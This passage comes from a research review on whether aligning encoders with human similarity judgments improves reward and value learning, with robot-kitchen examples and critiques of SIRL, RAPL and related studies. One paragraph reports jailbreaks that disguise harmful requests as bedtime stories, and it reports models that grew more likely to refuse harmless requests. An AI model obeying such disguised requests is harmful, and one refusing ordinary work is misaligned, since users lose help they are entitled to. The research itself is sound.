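Fitting the teacher to human judgments added 11 to 16 points of agreement for every student. Copying a teacher that had not been fitted to them added 14 points for the ViT-L classifier but only one for DINOv1, and it lowered DINOv2's agreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the improvement in one-shot learning came largely from the teacher and the training method, which suggests that agreement was not its main cause. Adding the judgments improved one-shot accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of student and dataset. The improvements were small, but the overall effect was statistically significant.

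The choice of triplets mattered more. Students trained on randomly drawn triplets did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot learning than those trained on triplets drawn from clusters. Triplets drawn using ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those drawn from clusters. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at separating broad groups, which an engineer could provide without asking people which images look similar.

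However, the control does not remove all human influence. SigLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so even the unfitted teacher contained some information about how people group things. The comparison measures what similarity judgments add to a teacher that already has this information. They might add more to one trained on images alone.

Training on human judgments did change which details the students ignored. For the ViT-B classifier, the researchers found the 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, on which the versions trained with and without the judgments disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the two pictures in each pair were in content. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the version trained with the judgments and −0.12 with those from the other version, which seemed to separate pictures by superficial features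 such as whether they were in colour. An encoder that ignores such features might work better in a friend's darker kitchen, although one-shot classification is a poor test of that.

The evidence that the content of the human judgments matters is weaker for BREEDS. Some students did better than the teacher on one of its datasets, and the teacher improved after training on its own AligNet labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that the human judgments matter more there. But cluster-based training on ImageNet photographs could produce the same result. Training on the same photographs without human judgments would test this.

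### What the changes could do to a reward

If gLocal's transformation matrix W is invertible, any linear reward on the transformed features is also a linear reward on the original ones, apart from a constant. A linear head can therefore express the same rewards with or without the transformation, but the transformation changes which one it learns from limited feedback. This fits the finding that few-shot accuracy generally improved most when examples were scarce.

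In the eight scenes with full and empty cups, category received 36 times as much credit for the owner's choices as fullness did. gLocal tends to move broad categories farther apart. If it doubled the distance between plates and sponges and left fullness unchanged, category would receive 144 times as much credit, and the robot would need more corrective comparisons to learn that the owner cares about full cups. If she cared about the difference between plates and sponges instead, the robot would learn that sooner. The few-shot results are consistent with this trade-off because gLocal helped most on broad categories and sometimes hurt on textures.

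AligNet changes the encoder's internal weights, so it could also add or remove information that a reward needs. Recognition tests might not reveal this, because a classifier can name a cup correctly without representing how full it is. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their method ignores the context in which people judge similarity. If a user cared about fullness, fitting the encoder to their preferences, as Tian and colleagues do for robot rewards, would stretch differences in fullness instead of differences in category.

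## Do human similarity judgments help a system learn rewards and values?

Two studies have tested whether people's similarity judgments help a system learn preferences and values. In one, judgments about which robot movements were alike made it easier to learn preferences about those movements. In the other, learners usually picked up moral and other values better when the similarities they relied on were closer to people's. Neither study tested the learned preferences or values under a real distribution shift, and participants in the robot study were told which features mattered before they made any judgments.

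### The two most similar of three movements

A preference comparison teaches a robot both which features of its behaviour matter and how much the user cares about each. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach the features separately from the preferences. They showed people three robot trajectories (complete movements from start to finish) and asked which two were most alike. They trained an encoder on the answers, then fitted a separate reward head to each user's preference comparisons. Two users may disagree about whether a mug should pass near a laptop, but both need an encoder that represents how near it passes.

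If a person picks trajectories P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, the loss for that answer is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between the encoder's vectors for two trajectories, and α is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when d between P₁ and P₂ is smaller than d between either of them and N by at least α.

The owner might compare three videos from her kitchen. In video A the robot carries one mug along the left side of the counter, in B it carries one mug along the right side, and in C it shoves three mugs along the left side. If the encoder has one feature for the side and one for the number of mugs, and a change in either counts as 1, the squared distances are 1 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 2 between B and C. The owner cares about how many mugs move, so she picks A and B as the most similar pair. With a margin of 0.5,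 the loss is 0.5. Training can remove this loss by stretching the difference in number to 1.25 or by shrinking the difference in side, and either change makes her preference easier to learn.

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method in two simulated environments. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid that contains two obstacles and a laptop. In JacoRobot, an arm with seven joints moves over a table near a person and a laptop. The encoder received positions and angles, not camera images. A program simulated the user, and its rewards were weighted sums of four features in each environment. For the arm, these were its height above the table, whether it held its load upright, and its distances from the laptop and the person. The program answered each similarity question by picking the two trajectories whose features were closest.

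The baselines were an encoder trained to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input, encoders trained on the preference comparisons of one, 10 or 50 simulated users, and a network with random starting weights. Every method that used human answers got the same number of them, between 100 and 1,000. The researchers then learned 20 new rewards on each encoder, using 10 to 190 preference comparisons per reward, and checked how well the rewards predicted other comparisons.

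With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL beat every baseline in both environments. In the grid, 100 answers worked about as well. For the arm, 100 answers were too few, and SIRL either performed at chance level or did no better than the reconstruction method, depending on how its training began. Encoders trained on preference comparisons often did worse on new rewards than the network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these encoders learned features that correlated with the training users' rewards but did not cause them.

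Matching the methods on the number of answers slightly favours SIRL. A similarity answer picks one of three pairs, so it can carry up to 1.58 bits, whereas a preference between two trajectories carries at most 1 bit. The person also has to watch three trajectories to give a similarity answer, instead of two for a preference.

### Ten participants and what they had heard

The test with real people was smaller. Ten participants, most with a technical background, used the simulated arm with only two features, its height above the table and its distance from the laptop. The experimenters explained both features and gave examples of preferences a person might have. Each participant then answered 100 similarity questions. Afterwards the experimenters assigned each participant a preference, such as wanting the robot to stay high above the table in a smoky kitchen, and asked for 100 preference comparisons.

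The encoder trained on all 1,000 similarity answers predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network. Rewards learned on it also predicted participants' choices better (p = 0.025), though the gain was much smaller than in simulation. To test new users, the researchers trained the encoder on nine participants' answers and learned a reward for the tenth, leaving out each participant in turn. The result was almost the same (p = 0.043). An owner could therefore benefit from other people's existing similarity judgments, which would spare her most of the work.

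The user study tested generalization to a new person but not to a new setting. All ten participants had heard about the same two features and judged movements over the same table with the same laptop, and the test comparisons came from the same pool of trajectories as the training ones. The only baseline was the random network, which received no human answers beyond each user's preference comparisons. The user study therefore can't show whether 1,000 similarity answers help more than 1,000 extra preference comparisons would, although the simulations suggest they do.

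Bobu and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' representation. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against the other when judging similarity. If they did so by deciding which feature mattered more, their answers reflected preferences that the similarity judgments were meant to exclude.

### Learning which actions people approve of

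Wynn and colleagues, whose theory of smooth scores was described earlier, also ran experiments with 50 short descriptions of actions adapted from a dataset about justice, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or rescuing a swimmer only because she was flirting. They asked 200 people to rate the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100, without mentioning any purpose. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten values, with 20 people for each value. The values included morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty, as well as how enjoyable or difficult an action was.

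The learner had to find highly rated actions by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps it saw 10 randomly chosen actions, picked one and received that action's average human rating, plus a little noise. Its representation was a fixed table of similarities between actions, which it used to predict the ratings of untried actions, as in the theory. In the first phase it could choose from only 25 of the 50 actions. In the second it chose from the other 25 and received no further training.

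The researchers varied agreement with people in three ways. First, in a simulation with invented scores, they computed the similarity table from the scores, then replaced the scores of some actions with random numbers and recomputed the table. They repeated this more than 2,300 times with three learning algorithms: Gaussian process regression, kernel regression and support vector regression. Second, for the human ratings, they used kernel regression with similarity tables from 20 language models whose rank correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Third, they blended each model's table with the human one in gradually increasing proportions.

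In the simulation, the rank correlation between agreement and average reward was 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the algorithm. When agreement was too low, the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately. But the perfect table came directly from the scores, so this part of the study measures agreement with the reward and doesn't show whether people's general sense of similarity helps.

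Human similarity ratings are relevant to how well a system learns rewards. The table gives the rank correlation between how closely a language model's similarities agree with people's ratings and the average reward of a learner that used those similarities. In the last column, agreement is measured only on pairs with one action from the first phase and one from the second.

| Value | First phase | Unseen actions | Unseen actions, agreement on joining pairs only |
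|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Agreement with human judgments mattered more for unseen actions than for actions the learner could try. This makes sense, because trial and error can correct a bad similarity table. Agreement accounts for about 40% of the variance in reward on unseen actions for morality and about 5% for enjoyability. The last column supports the theory's prediction that mistakes about how new actions relate to known ones do the most harm.

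Difficulty is the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because it varies with each person's abilities, so a shared sense of similarity carries little information about it. They suggest that agreement with one particular person's similarity judgments might help with such ratings. A kitchen owner's preferences could easily be just as individual, but every rating in this study is an average over about 20 people.

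The evidence for these correlations is weaker than the reported significance suggests. With 20 language models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for correlations as low as 0.13, which is possible only if the 100 repeated runs of each model count as separate evidence. The blending experiment is more convincing because it changes only the similarities. Every language model performed better as its similarity table moved closer to the human one.

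That experiment still gives the learner information a robot wouldn't have, because the human table includes ratings of how similar each unseen action is to each known one. In the kitchen, this would be like telling the robot in advance how similar a wine glass is to a mug, which an encoder has to work out for itself.

### No U, and a doubtful measure of safety

Wynn and colleagues report no sign of the U-shape that the few-shot theorem predicts, but their experiments were very unlikely to produce one. Replacing scores with random numbers rarely makes agreement strongly negative, as with the random swaps in the teaching experiments, and all 20 language models agreed with people to some extent. By the earlier conversion, rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.40 correspond to about 52% and 63% triplet agreement, so every model is on the right-hand side of the theorem's U.

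Wynn and colleagues also tested whether agreement makes learning safer, since a robot that learns by trial and error can do harm while it learns. They counted how often the learner chose an action rated below 50. On unseen actions, learners with higher agreement chose fewer such actions for every value except difficulty. Results in the first phase were mixed, and learners with higher agreement chose slightly more such actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty.

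The researchers explain that these learners chose more actions rated just under 50 and far fewer rated near 0. This is plausible, but it makes the number of choices rated below 50 a poor measure of safety. A learner that picks ten actions rated 48 has ten bad choices, and one that picks two actions rated 5 has only two. Adding up how far each choice falls below 50 gives 20 for the first learner and 90 for the second, which is closer to what most people mean by harm.

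Nine large language models also played the game directly, reading the actions and their past rewards as text. Most of them made fewer than one immoral choice on average, so there was little for agreement with human judgments to explain. The correlation between this agreement and the average reward was 0.1.

### Similarity in general and similarity for a purpose

The participants who rated the similarity of Wynn and colleagues' actions did not know what the ratings were for, and different people rated the values. The similarity judgments were independent of the reward in this respect, but the choice of actions weakens that independence. Of the 50 descriptions, 23 begin with "Refuse" or "Demand", and most of those describe someone being unreasonable. A person or a language model that grouped the sentences only by their first word would get part of the moral ranking right. A more varied set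 of actions might show a weaker relationship.

SIRL's similarity judgments were much closer to the reward. In simulation, the same four features determined both. In the study with real participants, the experimenters named the two features that all the assigned preferences depended on. Tian and colleagues go further and derive their triplets from the user's reward. The closer the similarity question is to the reward, the more its answers should help a system learn that reward, and the less reason there is to expect them to help with a different one.

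If someone asks the owner which two of the three kitchen videos are most alike and gives no reason, she may well pick A and C, in which the robot moves along the same side of the counter. The loss is again 0.5, but training now removes it by increasing the difference in side or shrinking the difference in number. The encoder becomes less sensitive to the one thing she cares about. Because SIRL worked best with a frozen encoder, the reward head could not correct a serious distortion of this kind.

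A direct test would collect similarity judgments and then train a system on a reward that depends on a feature the judges ignored. Wynn and colleagues came closest, with a control in which an action's reward was the number of characters in its description. During learning, the system earned an average of 70.2 with the human similarity table and 80.4 with a table based on length. On unseen actions, it scored higher with the human table (48.3) than with the length table (44.3), even though the length table describes this reward perfectly. The researchers attributed the reversal to a few unlucky splits of the 50 actions. With so few actions, a low score on unseen ones can come from the split as easily as from the similarities.

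Purpose can also change from one request to the next. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024), a robot that can't safely do what a person asks offers the most similar thing it can do. In one simulation, the available objects are a red mug, a red bowl and a brown bowl. If the robot can't grasp the red bowl, the brown bowl is the better substitute for someone who wants soup, but the red mug may be better for someone arranging things by colour. The system's similarity measure therefore depends on the person's intent.

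Language models show a similar pattern. Written descriptions of values barely helped Liu and colleagues predict spillover from one value to another, but a text encoder predicted it substantially better from examples of responses that followed or violated each value. This fits the view that values resemble each other more in the behaviour they call for than in their definitions.

### Later work on robots and language models

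In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used SIRL's loss but did not ask people to judge similarity. They object that judging similarity is a chore unrelated to what users want to do, and that SIRL's experimenters told participants what to prefer. They had 25 people design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost objects, choosing from thousands of animations, sounds and head movements. When a participant tried some options and skipped others, the researchers treated the tried options as similar to one another and different from the skipped ones. Each such action took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 for an explicit choice among three options.

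A new group of 42 people then ranked signals. When the learned features were also trained to reconstruct the signals, rewards built on them predicted these rankings best for animations and sounds. For head movements, a random network did as well as the best trained ones. With simple linear rewards, some version of the method came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. Features from large pretrained video and sound encoders did badly in most of these comparisons, which is further evidence that general pretraining alone is not enough for learning preferences.

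These participants had preferences of their own, which removes SIRL's most serious weakness. But trying an option shows interest, so the data are closer to preferences than to similarity judgments. Dennler and colleagues also did not compare their features with SIRL's, so the study does not replicate SIRL's finding. The new group ranked signals for the same robot from the same database, so again only the people changed.

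*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real shift. The study started from 251,334 human judgments of everyday actions and turned each into ten numbers that record which moral category the action belongs to, such as harm or loyalty, and how typical the action is of that category. Two actions count as similar if their numbers are close. Nobody rated similarity directly, so this is moral similarity derived from the value judgments themselves.

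They trained four language models to reproduce these similarities in their internal representations, without training them on any responses to moral questions. For comparison, they used the same judgments in direct preference optimization, a standard method for training a model to favour good responses over bad ones. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a bedtime story. In Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 26.2% to 14.7% after similarity training and rose to 37.6% after preference training. The rate also fell after similarity training and rose after preference training in the other three models. Preference training made the models much better at answering moral questions but hardly changed their internal similarities.

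Similarity training on shuffled judgments also made attacks succeed less often. The reduction was a fifth as large as with the real judgments in Qwen3-8B and two-thirds as large in gpt-oss-20b, which already resisted most attacks. The shuffled judgments probably kept some real structure, because Li and colleagues selected the shuffled versions that agreed best with people. The three Qwen models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of their added resistance may be general caution. The gpt-oss-20b model, which had refused harmless requests very often, refused fewer of them and also resisted more attacks.

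Li and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B at 20 points during training. Agreement with the human moral similarities explained 86% of the variation in attack success. Late in training, when agreement fell from 0.24 to 0.20, attack success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. This reversal makes it less likely that the two were correlated only because both changed with time. But all the measurements come from one training run of one model, so they don't show whether the relationship holds across models, which an engineer choosing between models needs to know.

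## Do rewards built on preference-aligned encoders carry over to a new robot?

SIRL's user study changed the person but kept the same robot and table, while Tian and colleagues changed the robot. Their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), uses all of the user's feedback to train the encoder. In simulation, the resulting reward worked for a robot arm that appeared in none of the training videos. Rewards learned directly from the same feedback failed on both the original arm and the new one. RAPL therefore learned a better reward from a few rankings, but there is little evidence that its performance dropped less on the new arm. The study is also weak evidence about general agreement with people, because the same reward ranked the training videos and scored the results.

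### From ranked videos to a reward

The user watches three videos and ranks them from best to worst. Tian and colleagues turn the ranking into a similarity triplet with the best video as the anchor, so the second-best video should lie closer to the best than the worst one does. They train the encoder on these triplets with the Bradley–Terry model, using distances between videos in place of rewards:

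P(B is closer to A than C is) = exp(−d(A, B)) / (exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C)))

If the encoder places B at a distance of 0.4 from A and C at a distance of 0.9, the model assigns a probability of 62% to the user's ranking of B as more similar to A than C is. Training raises that probability by moving B closer to A or C farther away.

The distance d has to compare two videos that may run at different speeds. Tian and colleagues use optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement. Every frame in a video carries equal weight, and a transport plan moves the weight from the frames of one video to the frames of the other. Moving weight between two frames adds more to the plan's total when their features differ more. The distance between the videos is the smallest total any plan can achieve. In practice, they add a term that smooths the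 plan and makes it faster to compute.

Suppose the encoder's only feature is the number of cups touching the robot's gripper. In a video the owner likes, the robot moves one cup, comes back and moves another, so three frames have the values 1, 0 and 1. In another video it shoves three cups at once and then stops, giving 3, 0 and 0. The matching with the smallest total difference pairs the 3 with a 1, one of the 0s with the other 1, and the two remaining 0s with each other. The distance is the average difference, (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1. A video of a robot that starts late, with values 0, 1 and 1, is at distance 0 from the preferred video, because frames are matched regardless of when they occur.

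The same plan supplies the reward. Each frame of a new attempt gets minus its share of the cost of matching the attempt to a preferred video, so the frame with three cups gets −2/3. RAPL uses the user's rankings to teach the encoder which differences matter, and it has no reward head to train, so it also needs examples of good behaviour. Tian and colleagues gave it ten expert videos and matched each attempt to the closest one.

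### Pushing two objects together

In the simulations, the user was a program with a fixed reward. In the main task, a robot pushes two objects to a goal, and the reward favors keeping them together. The reward is minus the distance from the goal to the farther object, minus the distance between the objects. Suppose the objects are 3 and 4 units from the goal in the same direction. The reward is −4 − 1 = −5. If the robot pushes only the nearer object to the goal, the reward drops to −4 − 4 = −8, although the scene looks more like the finished task. If it moves both objects 2 units toward the goal, the reward rises to −2 − 1 = −3.

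Tian and colleagues built a pool with about equal numbers of good, middling and bad videos, and the program ranked 150 triplets drawn from it at random. An engineer could not balance the pool this way for a real user, whose reward is unknown. Every robot then learned with the same algorithm and received the true positions of the objects instead of camera images, so any difference between the policies came from the reward.

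RAPL was compared with several baselines. One was a network trained to predict the reward directly from the same 150 triplets, the approach Christiano and colleagues made standard. Another used an encoder tuned on 500 demonstrations to recognize progress through the task. The rest combined RAPL's optimal-transport reward with general-purpose encoders, including one trained on ImageNet photographs and two, MVP and R3M, trained on first-person video.

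In a simple two-dimensional simulator called X-Magical, direct reward learning did nearly as well as RAPL. RAPL's robots succeeded about 60% of the time at grouping and about 80% of the time in a task where the user wanted the robot to stay out of a forbidden zone. Robots trained on the true reward did about equally well. In the forbidden-zone task, RAPL's robots learned faster, reaching 70% success after 10 rounds of training, compared with 100 rounds for the true reward. A reward that grades every frame by its closeness to a good video can give the robot more guidance during the task.

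In a more realistic simulator with a Franka robot arm, RAPL's robots succeeded about 70% of the time, again close to the result with the true reward, while none of the competing methods got much above 10%. In a harder version, the table also held cubes that the user wanted left alone, and the objects' colours were irrelevant. RAPL's robots succeeded about 65% of the time there, and the other methods stayed at or below about 10%.

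As the arithmetic above suggests, the progress encoder failed because it favours a robot that pushes one object to the goal first. When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference, so that only progress mattered, RAPL with 150 rankings ended up doing about as well as the progress encoder with 500 demonstrations.

RAPL also needed few rankings. With 25, 50, 100 and 150 triplets, its success rate in the Franka grouping task was about 45%, 58%, 65% and 70%, so each doubling added roughly ten points. Direct reward learning improved only slightly when the researchers doubled its feedback to 300 queries. They report that RAPL outperformed it "by 75%" with half the data, which could mean the direct method reached either 40% or about 18%. Either way, RAPL did better with 25 triplets than direct learning did with 300 queries.

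Two checks help explain why the direct method failed. After 350 rounds of training, its robots earned high scores from the learned reward while their true success rate stayed near zero, so the search for a good policy had worked but the reward was wrong. Heatmaps of the images showed that the network trained on 150 triplets relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder relied more on the objects, the point of contact and the goal.

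RAPL tuned only the last layer of the same kind of network as the ImageNet encoder, so the rankings only changed how the network combined features it had already learned from ImageNet. Those features must have contained enough information for a good reward, but the untuned ImageNet encoder produced a useless one from the same ten expert videos. Muttenthaler and colleagues found something similar in few-shot learning, where a linear transformation improved an encoder without adding any information to it.

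### From a Franka arm to a Kuka arm

Tian and colleagues tested transfer by training RAPL and the direct method on videos of the Franka arm and then using the learned rewards to train a Kuka arm. RAPL's reward compared frames of the Kuka arm with expert videos of the Franka. Kuka robots trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while the competing methods barely got above zero.

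These success rates cannot show which reward transferred better, because the direct method's success rate was already near zero on the Franka arm and had little room to fall. The correlations with the true reward are more informative. For each of 100 videos, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards over the course of the video, then averaged the results.

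| Reward | Franka, grouping | Kuka, grouping | Franka, cluttered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward learning | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| MVP, tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

On the new arm, RAPL's correlation fell by 0.12 (20% of its starting value) and the direct method's by 0.07 (18%). RAPL's correlation was about one and a half times the direct method's on both arms, but tuning the encoder did not visibly reduce the loss from changing robots. The paper reports no spread for these averages, so even the small difference between the two losses may be noise.

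An engineer would still prefer RAPL, since a reward that starts at 0.59 can lose a fifth and remain useful. RAPL's correlation of 0.47 on the Kuka arm was enough to train a good policy, whereas the direct method's 0.38 on the Franka was not. The threshold for training a good policy may lie between these values, or the correlation may miss what makes a reward good enough. It measures whether a reward rises and falls at the right moments within a video, and a reward can do this well while scoring a bad video above a good one. The table also omits the progress encoder, which might have scored fairly well because the true reward tends to rise as the objects near the goal.

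In X-Magical, the researchers learned the grouping reward from videos of a short stick pushing objects, then used it to train a medium stick. Success rose from about 60% with the short stick to about 80% with the medium one, mostly because a longer stick can more easily keep two objects together. The result still shows that the reward did not depend solely on how a short stick behaves.

A new arm is also a fairly mild shift for a reward that depends on objects. The table, the objects, the goal and the user's preference all stayed the same, and the image changed only in the part that RAPL's encoder had learned to discount. The friend's kitchen would change the cups and the counter, which the encoder has learned to attend to. If the owner's cups were all white and the friend's are glass, the Franka and Kuka results give no indication of how the encoder would represent the glass ones.

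### Twenty rankings from a real person

The first RAPL paper used no real human feedback and left this to future work. In the extended paper, Tian and colleagues ran three tasks on a real Franka arm. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a bag of chips by its edges, and hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl.

For each task, the researchers first trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing the job, some of which the user disliked. They recorded videos of the policy, and the user ranked the videos within each of 20 sets. RAPL tuned its encoder on these 20 rankings and generated 200 more automatically. The researchers then adjusted the policy with direct preference optimization, which needs only rankings, not a simulator or trial and error on the robot.

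They tested every policy on 15 arrangements of the objects per task, and the user judged each attempt good or bad. The table gives the share of attempts judged good, and the averages are over the three tasks.

| Source of the training rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| The user, 100 rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
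| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct reward learning, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward learning, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Progress encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Using 20 rankings by the user, RAPL matched the policy trained on 100. Those 20 would take less than an hour at the pace Tian and colleagues report. RAPL's advantage over direct learning from the same 20 rankings is too large to be luck. Its advantage over direct learning from 60 rankings is less certain, because a gap between 0.67 and 0.50 over 45 attempts each would arise by chance about one time in ten. Comparisons within one task mean little, because a single attempt moves a task's score by 0.07.

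These tests used the same robot and setting as the training videos, with the objects moved around. They show that RAPL works with a real person's rankings, but not whether its reward carries over to a new robot or a new kitchen.

### The same reward on both sides

Tian and colleagues take triplet agreement from Sucholutsky and Griffiths, but in their method, RAPL, two videos are similar if the user likes them about equally, whether or not they look alike.

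This makes the argument circular as evidence that agreement predicts a good reward. In the simulations, one formula ranked the triplets that defined agreement, supplied the true reward for the correlations and determined which attempts counted as successes. An encoder that placed all the videos along a line in order of their reward would match the user on every triplet and would also be an excellent basis for learning that reward. So the advantage of RAPL's tuned encoder over an untuned one shows little more than that information about the reward helps a system learn it. The result is still a finding about where to use feedback, because the direct method had the same information and made poor use of it.

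Tian and colleagues chose this notion of similarity because they want a representation that captures the user's preferences. If people's sense of similarity depends on the task, the user's reward is a reasonable guide to what she finds similar while she watches a robot work. But using the reward this way leaves no measure of agreement that is independent of it. The researchers also don't report how many held-out triplets each encoder got right, so even within their own experiments, readers can't check whether encoders that agreed more with the simulated user gave better rewards.

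The study also didn't test any encoder tuned on general similarity judgments, such as those from THINGS or NIGHTS. The results in the two papers therefore don't rule out that such an encoder would beat MVP and R3M.

RAPL received ten expert videos while direct learning received only the rankings, which complicates the comparison. Tian and colleagues partly answer this objection, because several competitors used the same videos with other encoders and failed, so expert videos alone are not enough. The videos may still explain why RAPL needs so few rankings, since they show which behaviour is good and the rankings are then needed only to determine which features matter. The appendix of the first paper describes the expert videos as coming from the pool of preference videos. If so, the only extra information is which videos in the pool are best, which is small, but the direct method never received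 it.

Two further limits matter for the kitchen. Each encoder was used for only one preference, whereas SIRL's simulations reused one encoder for 20 new rewards. An encoder tuned to an owner who wants objects grouped may have discarded whatever her friend cares about. The simulated user also never made a mistake. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite studies in which people labelling preferences disagreed about 25% of the time, and others in which a 10% error rate was enough to significantly damage the resulting behaviour. Tian and colleagues list noisy feedback, feedback from several people and a better choice of queries as future work.

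### Tests by other groups

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tried RAPL's triplets on a new robot body and got a very different result. In X-Magical, where a robot pushes three blocks into a zone, they learned rewards from videos of a gripper, a long stick and a short stick, then tested the rewards on a medium stick. The videos ranged from complete failures to complete successes.

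One method learned the reward directly from 5,000 simulated preference comparisons. The other trained an encoder on up to 128,000 ranked triplets and rewarded each frame for being close to the average of a set of goal images, using straight-line distance instead of optimal transport. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the total learned reward and the total true reward over 400 test videos per body.

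| Method | Gripper | Long stick | Short stick | Medium stick (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward learning | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Encoder trained on triplets | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The direct method scored much higher than the triplet method, even though the triplet method had far more feedback. The direct method averaged 0.80 on the three training bodies and scored 0.80 on the new one, while the triplet method went from an average of 0.47 to 0.44. As with the Franka and Kuka arms, the methods differed in their scores but hardly at all in how well they transferred, though this time the direct method was ahead. The new body, a medium stick, is an easy test of transfer because it falls between two of the sticks in the training videos.

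Mattson and colleagues suspect that the triplet method suffered from the mixed quality of the videos or from the simpler distance. RAPL's own triplets also mixed good and bad videos, which suggests that the cause was the distance or training on three bodies at once. The direct method failed with 150 triplets in the Franka simulation but excelled with 5,000 comparisons here, and the amount of feedback probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues had conceded that more data might make it work. An owner who will rank 20 videos and a laboratory with a simulated user may therefore need different methods.

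The policies Mattson and colleagues trained also give reason not to rely on the correlations. A progress encoder trained on the mixed videos scored 0.61 on the new body, yet its robots could not get a single block near the zone. A variant that first sorted the videos into groups by quality scored only 0.52, but its robots did almost as well as those of the direct method. The triplet method's robots did about as badly as those trained on a simple detector of goal images, although another passage in the paper places them far ahead.

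*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes optimal-transport rewards, the kind RAPL uses, because they ignore the order of events. In the cup example, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 counted as the same behaviour. Ignoring order is harmless when the robot only starts late, but a robot that wipes the counter and then drags wet cups across it could earn as much as one that moves the cups first. Fu and colleagues restrict the matching to frames that occur at about the same time in both videos.

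Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that this remedy fails when the expert works at a different speed from the robot. They construct a case in which a robot that visits every stage of a task in reverse earns the same optimal-transport reward as one that does the task correctly. Their own reward estimates the probability that the robot has passed through all the stages in the right order. On simulated manipulation tasks where the demonstration's timing didn't match the robot's, it achieved an average return of 0.50, where 1 is the expert's level, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matches individual frames. Plain optimal transport, for which Huey and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, scored zero at pressing a button and at closing a door. Because they used an off-the-shelf encoder, these results are evidence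 against RAPL's reward formula but don't test its tuned encoder.

Rajaram and colleagues also reward behaviour for resembling what the user liked, but they don't need expert videos. They train an encoder to separate the set of preferred behaviours from the set of rejected ones, and summarize the preferred set as one vector. The reward is the cosine similarity between the robot's encoded behaviour and that vector. Because the method compares whole sets, a few wrong labels do little harm. Its performance on simulated control tasks stayed stable with up to 20% of the labels wrong, while some competing methods lost up to 73% on some datasets. Combining this method with RAPL might remove the need for both expert videos and error-free labels, though Rajaram and colleagues did not test transfer to a new robot.

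Unlike RAPL, two more recent systems do not use human labels to train the encoder. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains one encoder on unlabelled behaviour from all users, freezes it, and uses the human labels only to train reward heads for groups of similar users. The reasoning is that each person supplies too few labels, with too many errors, to shape an encoder. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds its reward on a large pretrained vision-language model. Users name the qualities they care about in their own words, and the model scores the robot's video on each. Training freezes the vision encoder and adjusts the rest of the model.

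*CLIFT* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, uses a single expert's comparisons to choose among rewards that a vision-language model proposes. It then trains one reward model on all the tasks, in the hope that notions such as a secure grasp or smooth movement will carry over from one task to the next. In the kitchen, such a reward might favour handling cups gently before the owner had ranked any videos, but it would still need her rankings to learn that she wants them moved one at a time.

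## Which encoders give robot policies that survive visual change?

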